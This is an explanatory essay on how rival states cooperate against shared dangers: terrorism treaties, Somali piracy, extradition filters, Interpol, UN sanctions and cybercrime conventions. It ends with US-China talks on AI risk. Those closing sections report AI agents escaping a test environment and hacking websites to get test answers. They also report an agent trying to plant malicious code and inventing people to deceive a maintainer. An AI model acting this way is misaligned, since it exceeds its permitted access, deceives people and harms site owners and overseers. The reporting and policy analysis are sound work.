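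India has also tried to get around the deadlock. In October 2026, it asked for a planned treaty on crimes against humanity to include sufficiently grave terrorist acts, according to ETV Bharat's *Terrorist Acts Meeting Threshold Should Be Treated As Crimes Against Humanity* (2026). States hope to adopt the treaty at a conference in 2028. The law on such crimes concerns widespread or systematic attacks on civilians, so it would cover a long campaign of massacres but leave out many single attacks. Governments would also still have to decide whose campaigns to include.

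### Is the disagreement cultural?

Governments change their standards for who counts as a harmful actor according to who is fighting whom. Pakistan treats the Pakistani Taliban as terrorists and the armed struggle in Kashmir as legitimate. In the 1980s, the United States armed rebels in Nicaragua and Afghanistan while it condemned left-wing rebels elsewhere. Diplomats often present disputes over harmful actors as a clash between Western and non-Western values, but if that were the main cause, a government should judge similar acts in a similar way whoever commits them. The bargaining model explains these changes in standards without any difference in values.

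People's moral beliefs could still matter, because governments have to justify their positions to a public. Three large studies show how much those beliefs vary.

The broadest evidence of agreement comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), in which Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly, and respecting other people's property. They found 962 judgements, and in 961 of them people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of others.

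Most of the seven values concern how to treat one's own side, so people can share all of them and still disagree about a man who ambushes a foreign patrol. His village may call him brave and loyal, while the soldiers' families, who admire courage and loyalty just as much, call him a murderer. Curry and colleagues also measured only whether people considered each behaviour good, not which value they put first when two conflict.

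*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, found more variation. Visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and the study drew on 39.6 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. On average, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones.

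The researchers then compared 130 countries, which fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries than in the other two. In a cluster that included much of Latin America, people more strongly favoured characters of high social status. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

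In almost every country, people leaned the same way on the main questions, but some leaned more strongly than others. The participants were not a representative sample, since they chose to visit the site and many were young men. Because the deaths were accidents, the experiment provides a lot of evidence about whose life people would save but almost none about whom they would punish.

### Harm, blame and excuses

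Whether a killing counts as terrorism depends heavily on what the killer intended, and societies differ in how much weight they give to intentions. The anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues tested for this difference in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016). They studied 322 people in ten societies: eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers, plus Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. Participants heard stories in which someone stole, hit another person, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, deliberately in some versions and by accident in others.

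People in every society studied took intentions into account to some degree, most in the two Western societies and least on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The kind of harm mattered too. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia judged poisoning the water supply extremely harshly whether or not the culprit had meant to do it.

The researchers also asked participants about possible excuses for hitting someone. People broadly accepted self-defence and necessity, but disagreed more about whether insanity or an honest mistake made the act less bad.

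The study included about 32 people in each society and used only a few stories, so we can't infer from it how whole cultures judge political violence. It is also a poor guide to treaty negotiations, because diplomats from Fiji and Tanzania use legal systems that distinguish murder from accident much as American law does. But it does show that people can agree that an act is terrible and still disagree about how much to blame the person who did it.

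The UN dispute is similar. In Fuhrer's account of the March debate, no state denied that deliberately killing civilians or taking hostages was a grave wrong. The states argued about whether occupation, self-defence or official duty excused such acts or meant that a different body of law should judge them. Russia denied that its forces aimed at civilians in July, and did not defend killing them.

People could agree on which excuses are valid and still disagree about who is a harmful actor. If people everywhere accept self-defence, an occupying army and the people it occupies can both claim it, and each will say the other attacked first.

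## How states cooperate without agreeing on the enemy

States that can't agree on who is a terrorist may still agree that nobody should hijack an airliner. Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized more than 130 American aircraft, and many demanded to go to Cuba. The United States had no diplomatic relations with Cuba and had itself welcomed Cubans who escaped in stolen planes and boats. But in February 1973, the two governments agreed that each would return hijackers or put them on trial. Either could be lenient with someone who had fled a real danger of being killed for political reasons, as long as that person had hurt nobody and demanded no money.

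Hijackings to Cuba fell sharply, partly because of the agreement and partly because American airports had started searching all passengers a month before it. Cuba renounced the agreement in 1976 after a bomb killed 73 people on a Cuban airliner, an attack it blamed on the CIA.

### Treaties on acts

Most UN treaties against terrorism define an act and require member states to make it a crime in their own law, and either to extradite suspects or to send their cases to a prosecutor. The 1997 convention on terrorist bombings covers placing or setting off a bomb in a public place, a government building, a transport system or other infrastructure, with intent to kill, seriously injure or cause extensive destruction. The bomber's cause is no defence, and member states can't refuse extradition by calling the bombing political.

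The dispute over exemptions that has blocked the draft terrorism convention did not block the convention on bombings. Its members exempted armed forces in nearly the same words that the coordinator later proposed for the draft. They probably accepted the exemption more easily because a treaty on bombs has much less effect on who counts as a terrorist. But the dispute returned in 2002, when Pakistan joined and declared that the convention did not apply to armed struggles against foreign occupation. India, the United States and many European states objected.

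The 1999 convention on terrorist financing comes closer to a general definition. It covers paying for attacks intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government. Only four states had joined before September 2001, but nearly all have since. Ukraine brought a case under the convention at the International Court of Justice, accusing Russia of financing armed groups in eastern Ukraine. In 2024, the court ruled that "funds" did not include weapons or training, so a government can arm a group without financing it in the convention's sense. The court found that Russia had failed to investigate people suspected of financing terrorism, but rejected Ukraine's other claims under the convention.

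Russia proposed the convention on nuclear terrorism in 1998, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in 2005. The convention makes it a crime to possess radioactive material with intent to kill, injure or cause substantial damage. It does not address whether states may lawfully use nuclear weapons, so the nuclear powers could support it without giving anything up. Its effect is hard to judge because no terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon, either before or after the convention was adopted.

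### Piracy law

States agreed on how to treat pirates long before they negotiated over terrorism. Article 101 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) defines piracy as illegal violence, detention or robbery that the crew or passengers of a private ship commit for private ends against another ship on the high seas. Under universal jurisdiction, any state's navy may seize pirates there, and that state's courts may try them, whatever the nationality of the pirates or their victims.

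This definition is narrow enough to avoid most disputes between governments. A warship under its government's control can't commit piracy, and each coastal state remains responsible for its own waters. Lawyers disagree about whether "private ends" excludes all politically motivated acts or only those done on behalf of a state.

These limits also leave gaps. In 1985, Palestinian gunmen who had boarded the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* as passengers seized it and killed an American passenger. No second ship was involved, and the gunmen had a political aim. States responded in 1988 with a separate treaty on seizing ships, which requires neither a second ship nor a private motive.

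### Rival navies off Somalia

Somali piracy was the largest modern test of this law. Pirates attacked more than 200 ships a year between 2009 and 2011, according to MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026). In 2008, the Security Council allowed foreign navies to pursue pirates into Somali waters with the consent of Somalia's government, which was too weak to police those waters itself.

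The European Union, NATO and an American-led coalition each sent a naval force to fight piracy. China, Russia, India, Iran, Japan and South Korea sent warships under their own command. Pakistan, India's rival, was one of the countries that took turns commanding the coalition's force.

The navies had no single commander. From late 2008, their officers met regularly in Bahrain to compare plans, and the navies shared reports of attacks over an internet network. Merchant ships used a recommended corridor through the Gulf of Aden, where some navies patrolled sections and others escorted convoys. From 2012, China, India and Japan coordinated their convoy timetables to shorten ships' wait for an escort. A navy could take part in all this while revealing little more than where its escorts would be.

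Patrols protected everyone's trade, so states had a reason to free-ride. But navies also benefited from taking part. Each could watch the others at work, and China's got its first long experience of operating far from home. States had less reason to prosecute pirates. Universal jurisdiction allows a state to try pirates but doesn't require it to, and a trial meant flying in witnesses and perhaps letting the convicts stay permanently. Jack Lang, a UN adviser, reported in January 2011 that navies had released more than nine in ten of the pirates they caught. Kenya and the Seychelles later tried many pirates with foreign funding.

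The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from shipping companies, counted 219 Somali attacks in 2010, 237 in 2011, 75 in 2012, 15 in 2013 and none in 2015. Hijackings fell a year before attacks did, from 49 in 2010 to 28 in 2011, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 22% to 12%.

This order of events suggests that ships were becoming harder to capture. Crews sailed faster, put up barbed wire and built strongrooms where they could hide, and more companies hired armed guards. Pirates are not known to have hijacked any ship with armed guards in those years. Puntland, the region where many pirates were based, also set up a maritime police force with money from the United Arab Emirates. These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the navies. The navies probably helped most by arriving quickly, after a crew had locked itself in but before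 the pirates gained control.

### Has piracy returned?

Somali piracy has returned on a much smaller scale. MarineLink reports eight incidents in 2024, five in 2025 and 13 in the first seven months of 2026. From January to September 2026, Somali pirates carried out all eight of the world's ship hijackings and took 94% of the crew members held hostage, according to Xinhua's *Int'l maritime body urges vigilance amid resurgence of Somalia piracy* (2026). Worldwide, piracy and armed robbery at sea fell to 51 incidents, the fewest since 1992.

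The attacks have also become deadlier. In April, pirates seized the tanker *Honour 25*, and five of its crew were killed before it was recovered in September. They were apparently the first crew members killed by Somali pirates in over a decade, according to PortNews' *Global piracy drops to lowest level since 1992 with 51 incidents*. Puntland's forces captured 16 suspects.

Foreign navies still help each other's citizens. On 2 November 2026, the Indian Navy freed an Iranian fishing boat and its crew. The crew reportedly included two Somali security guards, so guards on board don't always prevent a hijacking. MarineLink's *Somali Pirates Hijack Iranian Dhow, Marking Fourth Off Somalia in 2026* (2026) adds that attacks on such boats probably often go unreported, and that pirates have justified the attacks by citing anger at illegal foreign fishing. These pirates see the fishing crews as the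 ones doing harm.

The same navies did not unite against the Houthis, who began attacking ships in the nearby Red Sea in November 2023. The Houthis controlled much of Yemen, had support from Iran, and said they were acting for the Palestinians. When the Security Council demanded in January 2024 that the attacks stop, Russia and China abstained. That month, a senior Houthi official said that Russian and Chinese ships had nothing to fear. Somali pirates had no powerful state behind them and did not promise safety to any country's ships, so rival states had the same reason to stop them. An attacker that can spare some countries' ships may persuade those countries' governments to stay out.

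### Filtering requests for help

Police usually need another government's help to catch someone abroad. Under the rule of dual criminality, a state helps prosecute or extradite someone only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. This lets governments work together on the crimes they both punish, even if they disagree about others.

Suppose country A wants to try an exiled blogger for calling its president a thief. Insulting the president carries up to five years in prison there. The blogger divides his time between B and C, so A asks both to extradite him. B punishes insults to its own president, so its court finds that the conduct is a crime in both countries. C has no such law, so A's request to C fails.

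A then accuses the blogger of fraud, claiming that he lied to readers when he asked for donations. Fraud is also a crime in C, so the new request meets the dual criminality requirement. That requirement protects the blogger from laws that C rejects, but to protect him from a false accusation under a law that C accepts, C's court has to ask why A wants him.

The political offence exception, which dates from the 19th century, lets a state refuse extradition for political crimes. It clearly covers treason and peaceful dissent, but violence is much harder to classify. In 1984, an American judge refused to send Joseph Doherty, a member of the Irish Republican Army, back to Britain, where a court had convicted him of killing a soldier. The judge considered the killing political. Although the United States and Britain were close allies, they needed a new treaty, in force from 1986, to remove the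 exception for most violent crimes.

Many modern treaties have narrowed the exception in the same way. They rely instead on a clause that lets a state refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their politics, religion or ethnic origin. The judge must then consider why the requesting government wants the suspect, rather than what he did, and this often requires accusing a foreign government of lying.

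### Interpol

Interpol, the police organisation with 196 member countries, circulates requests for help but can't arrest anyone. Its best-known tool is the red notice, a request for police everywhere to find a person and consider holding them for extradition. Each country decides under its own law what legal force a notice has. Article 3 of Interpol's constitution bans any activity of a "political, military, religious or racial character". When a case mixes politics with ordinary crime, Interpol's staff judge which predominates.

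This ban lets countries that distrust each other share one system for pursuing murderers and fraudsters, but governments have repeatedly abused that system. Bahrain obtained a red notice for Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled to Australia and become a refugee. Interpol's policy forbids notices against refugees when the request comes from the country they fled. Thai police nevertheless arrested him in November 2018 when he arrived on his honeymoon, after Australian police had told them he was coming. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months.

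Russia has tried several times to use Interpol against Bill Browder, a British investor who campaigned for sanctions on Russian officials. Interpol rejected the requests. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Interpol has checked Russian requests centrally before other members receive them.

Interpol strengthened its reviews in 2016, but it issues more than 10,000 red notices a year. If reviewers wrongly approved 1% of them, at least 100 people a year would risk arrest. The reviewers also depend largely on what the requesting government tells them, and a well-prepared false fraud charge against a critic looks much like a real one.

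### The Security Council's list

States can also name their enemies without defining what makes someone an enemy. In 1999, the Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban for sheltering Osama bin Laden. The sanctions grew to cover a list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaida and, since 2015, Islamic State. The list has about 250 people and 90 groups, and all states must freeze their assets, keep them from travelling and deny them arms.

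A committee of all 15 Council members decides by consensus who goes on the list. Any member can block a name by objecting or delay it for months by placing a hold. A state that fails to get a name through the committee can propose the listing as a resolution of the full Council, but a permanent member can veto the resolution.

India spent a decade trying to get Masood Azhar, the Pakistani leader of Jaish-e-Mohammed, onto the UN Security Council's sanctions list. The Council had listed the group in 2001, but China, Pakistan's ally, repeatedly blocked or delayed Azhar's listing. In February 2019, the group claimed a bombing that killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. After China placed another hold, the United States circulated a draft resolution that would have forced China to defend its position in public. China gave way in May, and the published reasons for the listing did not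 mention the Kashmir bombing.

The UN Security Council's Al-Qaida sanctions list works because the United States, Russia and China all had enemies linked to Al-Qaida. It does not include Hamas and Hezbollah, which the United States considers terrorist groups but Russia does not. Who is on the list can also change with states' interests. Ahmed al-Sharaa once led Al-Qaida's branch in Syria, and the United States offered $10 million for information about him. In November 2025, after he became Syria's president, the Council removed him from the list by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining.

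Consensus can also keep innocent people on the sanctions list. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent 11 years on it without a trial, and in 2008 the European Union's top court struck down the EU measure that froze his assets. The Security Council has since created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal. If the ombudsperson recommends it, the name comes off unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member takes the case to the Security Council. One state's objection in the committee can therefore still block a new listing, but it can't override the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name.

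### Two cybercrime conventions

Ransomware gangs and online fraudsters often work from one country and rob people in another. The first major treaty against them was the Budapest Convention of 2001, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 members as of June 2026. Russia, China and India have not joined.

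Russia wanted a UN treaty instead. In 2019, the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, over American and European opposition. At the final session in 2024, Iran forced seven votes to remove human rights safeguards, but only about 20 states supported it each time (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025, *From Budapest to Hanoi*). The Assembly then adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote.

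Much of the new treaty's text comes from the Budapest Convention. Members must outlaw hacking, illegal interception, online fraud and child sexual abuse material, among other things. Unlike the Budapest Convention, it also covers grooming children and sharing intimate images without consent.

The main objection is that a government can bring a law against dissent under the treaty's evidence-sharing rules by setting a long enough sentence. The treaty text (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025) provides for members to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A could not use the convention to have the blogger extradited for insulting the president, because that is not one of the crimes the convention creates. But A could ask for his emails, since the offence carries five years.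 C could refuse because it has no such crime. B could refuse if it had substantial grounds to believe that A wanted to punish him for his opinions, but nothing would stop B from helping.

The UN human rights office objected that states could decide for themselves when and how to apply many of the safeguards. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo note that members also agreed, for the first time in a UN crime treaty, that nothing in the treaty permits suppressing free expression and other basic freedoms. That provision gives a reluctant state a good reason to refuse a request for help, but it doesn't protect someone whose data is in a country that wants to help.

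Two other criticisms of the UN convention are weaker. One is that its fraud article could cover security researchers who deceive people to test a system, but the crime requires a loss of property and a dishonest aim of gain. The other is that its investigative powers can be used for crimes beyond those it lists, but so can the Budapest Convention's. The two treaties differ most in who can join. A country outside the Council of Europe can join Budapest only after a review of its laws and with the unanimous consent of the members, whereas any UN member can join the UN convention. The UN convention can therefore reach more of the places where criminals work, but its members have less reason to trust each other's requests.

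### The deadlock of 2026

Seventy-two states signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi in October 2025. Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, noted that Russia and China's allies signed alongside their adversaries. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. By 4 December 2026, it had 96 signatories, not including the United States, but only three ratifications, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

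The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Qatar rejected the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying that they conflict with Islamic law and its own laws and values. Qatar may still ban these acts under its own laws, but other members can't count on the treaty to make those laws match theirs, which is how the treaty was supposed to satisfy dual criminality.

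Signatories also disagree about how to run the treaty. At a meeting in Vienna in January 2026, Russia and the African states wanted to tightly limit how far companies, researchers and campaign groups could take part. The EU, Japan and some Latin American states wanted to give these groups broad access, partly because private companies hold much of the evidence and expertise. Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative reports that the African group rejected the chair's last compromise. The chair said, "Cybercriminals are very happy with the result." The rules were still unsettled in late November, and the next formal session is in January 2027.

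Governments are proposing to add more crimes through a protocol. Russia's list includes extremism and offences involving historical content, and China's includes intentionally spreading false information with AI, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want proof that existing law leaves a gap. If C joined a protocol that required its members to criminalise extremism, and A called the blogger an extremist, dual criminality might no longer protect him.

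### Actors that a state shelters

These devices work best against people whom no government wants to protect.

| Device | Works best against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaties on acts** | Methods that nearly every state fears, such as hijacking | New methods, and governments that support the attackers |
| **Piracy law** | Private criminals who attack ships of any country | Attacks by states, in coastal waters or perhaps for a political cause |
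| **Dual criminality and political filters** | People accused of crimes that most countries punish | Critics facing false charges; real offenders where laws differ |
| **Security Council list** | Groups without a protector on the Council | Groups that a permanent member or its ally protects |
| **UN Cybercrime Convention, once in force** | Fraudsters in countries willing to pursue them | Hackers whom a government employs or tolerates |

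Russia shows why the last gap matters. Alexander Seger, who used to run the secretariat of the Budapest Convention's committee, argued in Just Security that criminal hackers are fairly free to work in Russia as long as their targets are abroad. He expects the new convention to have little effect on them. Seger spent years promoting the rival treaty, but the new convention's text supports him. A member that won't extradite a suspect because he is its citizen must send the case to its own prosecutors, who may find there isn't enough evidence. Russian police can act when their government wants them to. In January 2022, they arrested 14 suspected members of the ransomware group REvil at America's request, but cooperation broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

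Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* explains that if members disagree about whether a state has kept its promises, they could take the dispute to arbitration, or to the International Court of Justice if they can't organise arbitration within six months. But members can opt out of this clause, and all three states that have ratified the convention did. Russia plans to ratify with reservations of its own, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, though it isn't yet clear what they will be.

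Democracies also shelter people whom other states accuse of terrorism. Cuba and Venezuela accused Luis Posada Carriles, a Cuban exile who had once worked for the CIA, of planning the 1976 airliner bombing, which he denied. In 2005 an American immigration judge ruled that the United States could not deport him to either country because he might be tortured. That concern may have been justified, but the United States never tried him for the bombing either, and he died in Florida in 2018.

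Sanctions have sometimes made a state give up a suspect. In 1991, the United States and Britain charged two Libyan agents with bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The attack had killed 270 people. Libya replied that under the treaty on attacks against aircraft, it could investigate its own citizens instead of extraditing them. The Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992, with China abstaining although it could have vetoed them. Seven years later, Libya handed the men over for trial by Scottish judges in the Netherlands, who convicted one and acquitted the other. Council sanctions can't force Russia, China or the United States to hand over suspects they shelter, because each can veto any sanctions proposed against it.

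## Whether AI is a danger that rival states share

Rival governments find it easiest to pursue criminals whom none of them shelters. Some American and Chinese researchers expect people who misuse AI to be such criminals, and therefore a common enemy. Others worry more that AI systems will escape human control and endanger everybody. Sceptics answer that the main danger to each country is the other, and that a shared risk won't persuade either to give up a lead in AI.

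### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

In January 2026, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published essays by American and Chinese members of a dialogue it runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing. In the opening essay of the collection, *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan of Brookings points out that for a few hundred dollars, anyone can use an AI model that programs better than all but the best humans. Such a model could help a small gang attack a bank or a power company. Chan worries especially that it could also help an amateur make a biological weapon.

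AI developers try to prevent this with safeguards such as training models to refuse dangerous requests and filtering their output. Chan worries that attackers will look for the model with the weakest safeguards in either country, which he calls "safety arbitrage". He wants the two countries to adopt common guidelines on what models must refuse, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up an emergency line. He added in an interview with Ryan Hass, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, that this doesn't require broad trust. Both countries are potential targets, and they can keep competing in AI.

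Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese members, agrees with Chan but thinks cooperation is feasible only under three conditions:

- It should deal with specific dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or banks, and leave political values aside.
- It should proceed in small, separate steps that build confidence without exposing much.
- It should not hold back economic development, including in poorer countries.

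Another Chinese member, Zheng Lefeng, doubts that two countries are enough. Nuclear non-proliferation relied on controlling scarce materials, whereas AI is cheap, commercial and easy to copy. If the United States and China tightened their rules, attackers could use the least regulated systems elsewhere. Zheng still considers this an easier subject than most, because neither country would have to limit its own AI development.

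Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, who also contributed to the collection, supports Chan's proposals but expects them to work only if the major powers stop using such technologies against each other. His objection is serious because, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), government analysts have already caught hostile states using advanced models to automate cyberattacks.

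### AI that escapes control

People lose control of an AI system if it acts against their intentions and they can't reliably stop it. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, warns that losing control could endanger Americans, Chinese and everyone else. Brundage and Werner argue in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that the two countries obviously share an interest in human survival, which many experts think superintelligent AI could threaten. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua hopes that a focus on such risks will help turn "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers".

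GCSP lists loss of control, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and mass manipulation as the extreme risks on which governments are beginning to agree, but calls loss of control the most debated and difficult to define.

AI also fits neither of the usual kinds of threat. An AI system that searched for poorly defended computers would choose its targets, as a common enemy does. But it would come from a company in one of the threatened countries. It might also harm a careful country because of a careless one, unlike the attacker in De Jaegher and Hoyer's model. So Brundage and Werner are right about the shared interest, but it doesn't follow that each country has enough reason of its own to be careful.

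### The rival as the main threat

Chris McGuire worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden administration. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he expects no good faith from Beijing on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that a general concern about misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China in particular around 2021 and 2022. A Bloomberg column reprinted by Jewish World Review notes that many people regard China itself as the AI safety threat.

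Chinese critics are just as suspicious. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Kimmel reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

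Leaders can believe in the shared danger and still race. Suppose a state that races alone gains a lead worth 5, and its rival loses 5. If one or both states race, there is also a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 80, an average loss of 8 each.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0, 0 | −13, −3 |
| **A races** | −3, −13 | −8, −8 |

This is a stag hunt. If A expects B to race, A should race too, because the danger will exist anyway and A can at least avoid falling behind. A should be careful only if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above five in eight. If each state would lose only 40 in the disaster, the average loss is 4, which is less than the lead is worth. Each state then does best to race whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

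These numbers are invented, and neither McGuire nor his critics argue in these terms. But the example separates two reasons for racing that people often confuse. A leader may race because he thinks disaster is unlikely, or because he fears disaster but doubts that the rival will hold back. Better evidence of the danger addresses only the first reason, since the second leader needs better evidence of the rival's restraint.

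Some people have changed their minds about which danger matters more. Brundage and Werner described Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, as advocating a world in which only the United States has very advanced AI. In September 2026, Amodei proposed an agreement with China, modelled on Cold War arms treaties, to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Trump has refused to slow down, according to Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*.

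### How much should talks try to achieve?

Even supporters of talks between the US and Chinese governments disagree about what the talks should be for. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want technical experts to meet regularly and compare ways of testing models and making them safer, without the two sides trading concessions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander's example is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Each country had its own reasons to keep that control, so neither depended on the other's promise.

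MacCarthy and Schonander quote two people who want to go further. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a way to manage crises, with red lines on AI-assisted hacking, biological risks, military escalation, theft of models and use by non-state actors. McGuire wants agreements that would probably put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think both goals are too ambitious until the United States and China have built some trust. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also supports talks but opposes any binding commitment, because the United States might keep its word while China did not.

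The theory of the two games suggests that these proposals suit different problems, although none of their supporters makes this argument. Exchanging information may be enough in a stag hunt, but only enforceable limits like those McGuire wants would help in a prisoner's dilemma. The maximum pressure he favors could make China more willing to accept such limits, but in a stag hunt it could do harm by persuading Chinese leaders that the United States intends to race.

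### What follows from safety arbitrage

If attackers choose the model with the weakest safeguards, AI safety is a weakest-link defence. Chan does not use that term, but his argument has the same structure as De Jaegher and Hoyer's. An American company's refusal to explain how to make a pathogen achieves little if a Chinese model provides the instructions, and vice versa. Each country therefore has reason to insist on safeguards as long as it expects the other to do so.

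Cooperation on safeguards also has an advantage over most arms agreements, because neither government has to admit inspectors to check the other's public models. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, observes that it is much harder to count algorithms, or find out everything they can do, than to count missiles. But a government can learn what a rival's public model refuses by asking it, as attackers do, at least for the requests it thinks to try.

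Rivals can't test a model from outside if its developer keeps it private, although it may be more dangerous than anything on sale. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

Attackers also care about how capable a model is. Suppose the best American model would give an attacker 10 units of help and the best Chinese one 7. If only the American model has safeguards, the attacker gets 7 instead of 10, so American safeguards help even if China has none. Brundage and Werner estimate that Chinese models match the best American ones some months later. One country's safeguards can therefore delay the danger, but not for long.

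A weakest-link defence becomes more fragile as the number of developers grows. China alone has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure in Thorbecke's column. Most are probably too weak to help much with a serious attack. But if ten developers had strong enough models, and each independently had a 95% chance of maintaining good safeguards, the chance that all ten would do so is about 60%.

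Chinese companies also publish most of their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of such models an unsolved technical problem, because users can change them without the developer's knowledge. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, including those held by attackers, so an agreement on safeguards would do the most good if it came before developers released a dangerous model.

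Other defences against AI misuse do not depend on a weakest link that both countries share. A bank that repairs its own software protects itself and may divert attackers to another bank. But a repair to software that everyone uses protects both countries, whoever pays for it. Brundage and Werner want the US government to fund such repairs to open-source code. Anthropic has given Mythos to about 150 organisations in 15 countries to help them secure their systems, but none is Chinese. The two governments could agree on safeguards for public models without sharing their best defensive tools.

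### What follows from an unknown threshold

Nobody knows how capable or how widely used AI would have to become before people lost control of it. Sullivan notes that some experts expect AI to take decades to spread fully, like other technologies, while others think superintelligence is a few years away. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that such uncertainty makes restraint less likely.

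Suppose that delaying the next generation of models by a month for more safety work does a state 1 unit of harm, and that a loss of control would do it 60. If experts know that the world needs between 10 and 30 more months of safety work, all equally likely, each month within that range reduces the risk by 5 percentage points. That is worth 3 units, so the state should accept the delay. If the range is 0 to 120 months, one more month is worth only 0.5. Doubt about whether the danger exists has a similar effect. A government that believes there is only a one in ten chance that the danger exists values the extra month at 0.3, even if the range is 10 to 30 months.

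If losing control of AI could kill everyone, restraint might be worthwhile in a very wide range of circumstances, but only leaders who take that possibility seriously would think so.

Loss of control may also combine an uncertain threshold with a weakest link, since one careless developer might be enough to cause it. This combination did the most damage to cooperation in the Vienna experiment. The players contributed small sums of money, so the comparison is loose, but the result counts against the idea that the size of the danger will be enough to unite the two countries.

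Governments have started to adopt a different kind of threshold. GCSP reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework apply extra scrutiny to models whose training takes around 10²⁶ calculations, and that a draft American law would set a comparable level. A shared number gives governments a definite target, but it marks where officials start looking closely, not where people would lose control. Hurlstone and colleagues' players treated the middle of a range as safe, and governments could make the same mistake with a legal threshold.

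### What happened in 2026

People are more likely to respond to a threat they can see, and AI became more visibly dangerous during 2026. Shared alarm in Washington and Beijing about Mythos led officials to discuss reviving an emergency channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Trump administration had previously shown little interest in such talks. This is the best evidence that a visible AI danger can bring the two governments together, although the alarm was about what people might do with Mythos, not about a loss of control.

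In July, the American company OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* explains that the agents went rogue only in the sense that they did something their supervisors did not want, and that they did it to find answers to the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

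Agents also exceeded their limits that month in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to the Serbian newspaper Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The institute stopped the test and found no harm to real users. It had given the agents internet access and adjusted some of the usual protections, so the result is better evidence of what they can do than of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

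CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) quotes experts who believe that familiar security measures can largely control these dangers. If they are right, each company and government can protect itself reasonably well, which weakens the case for cooperation between rivals.

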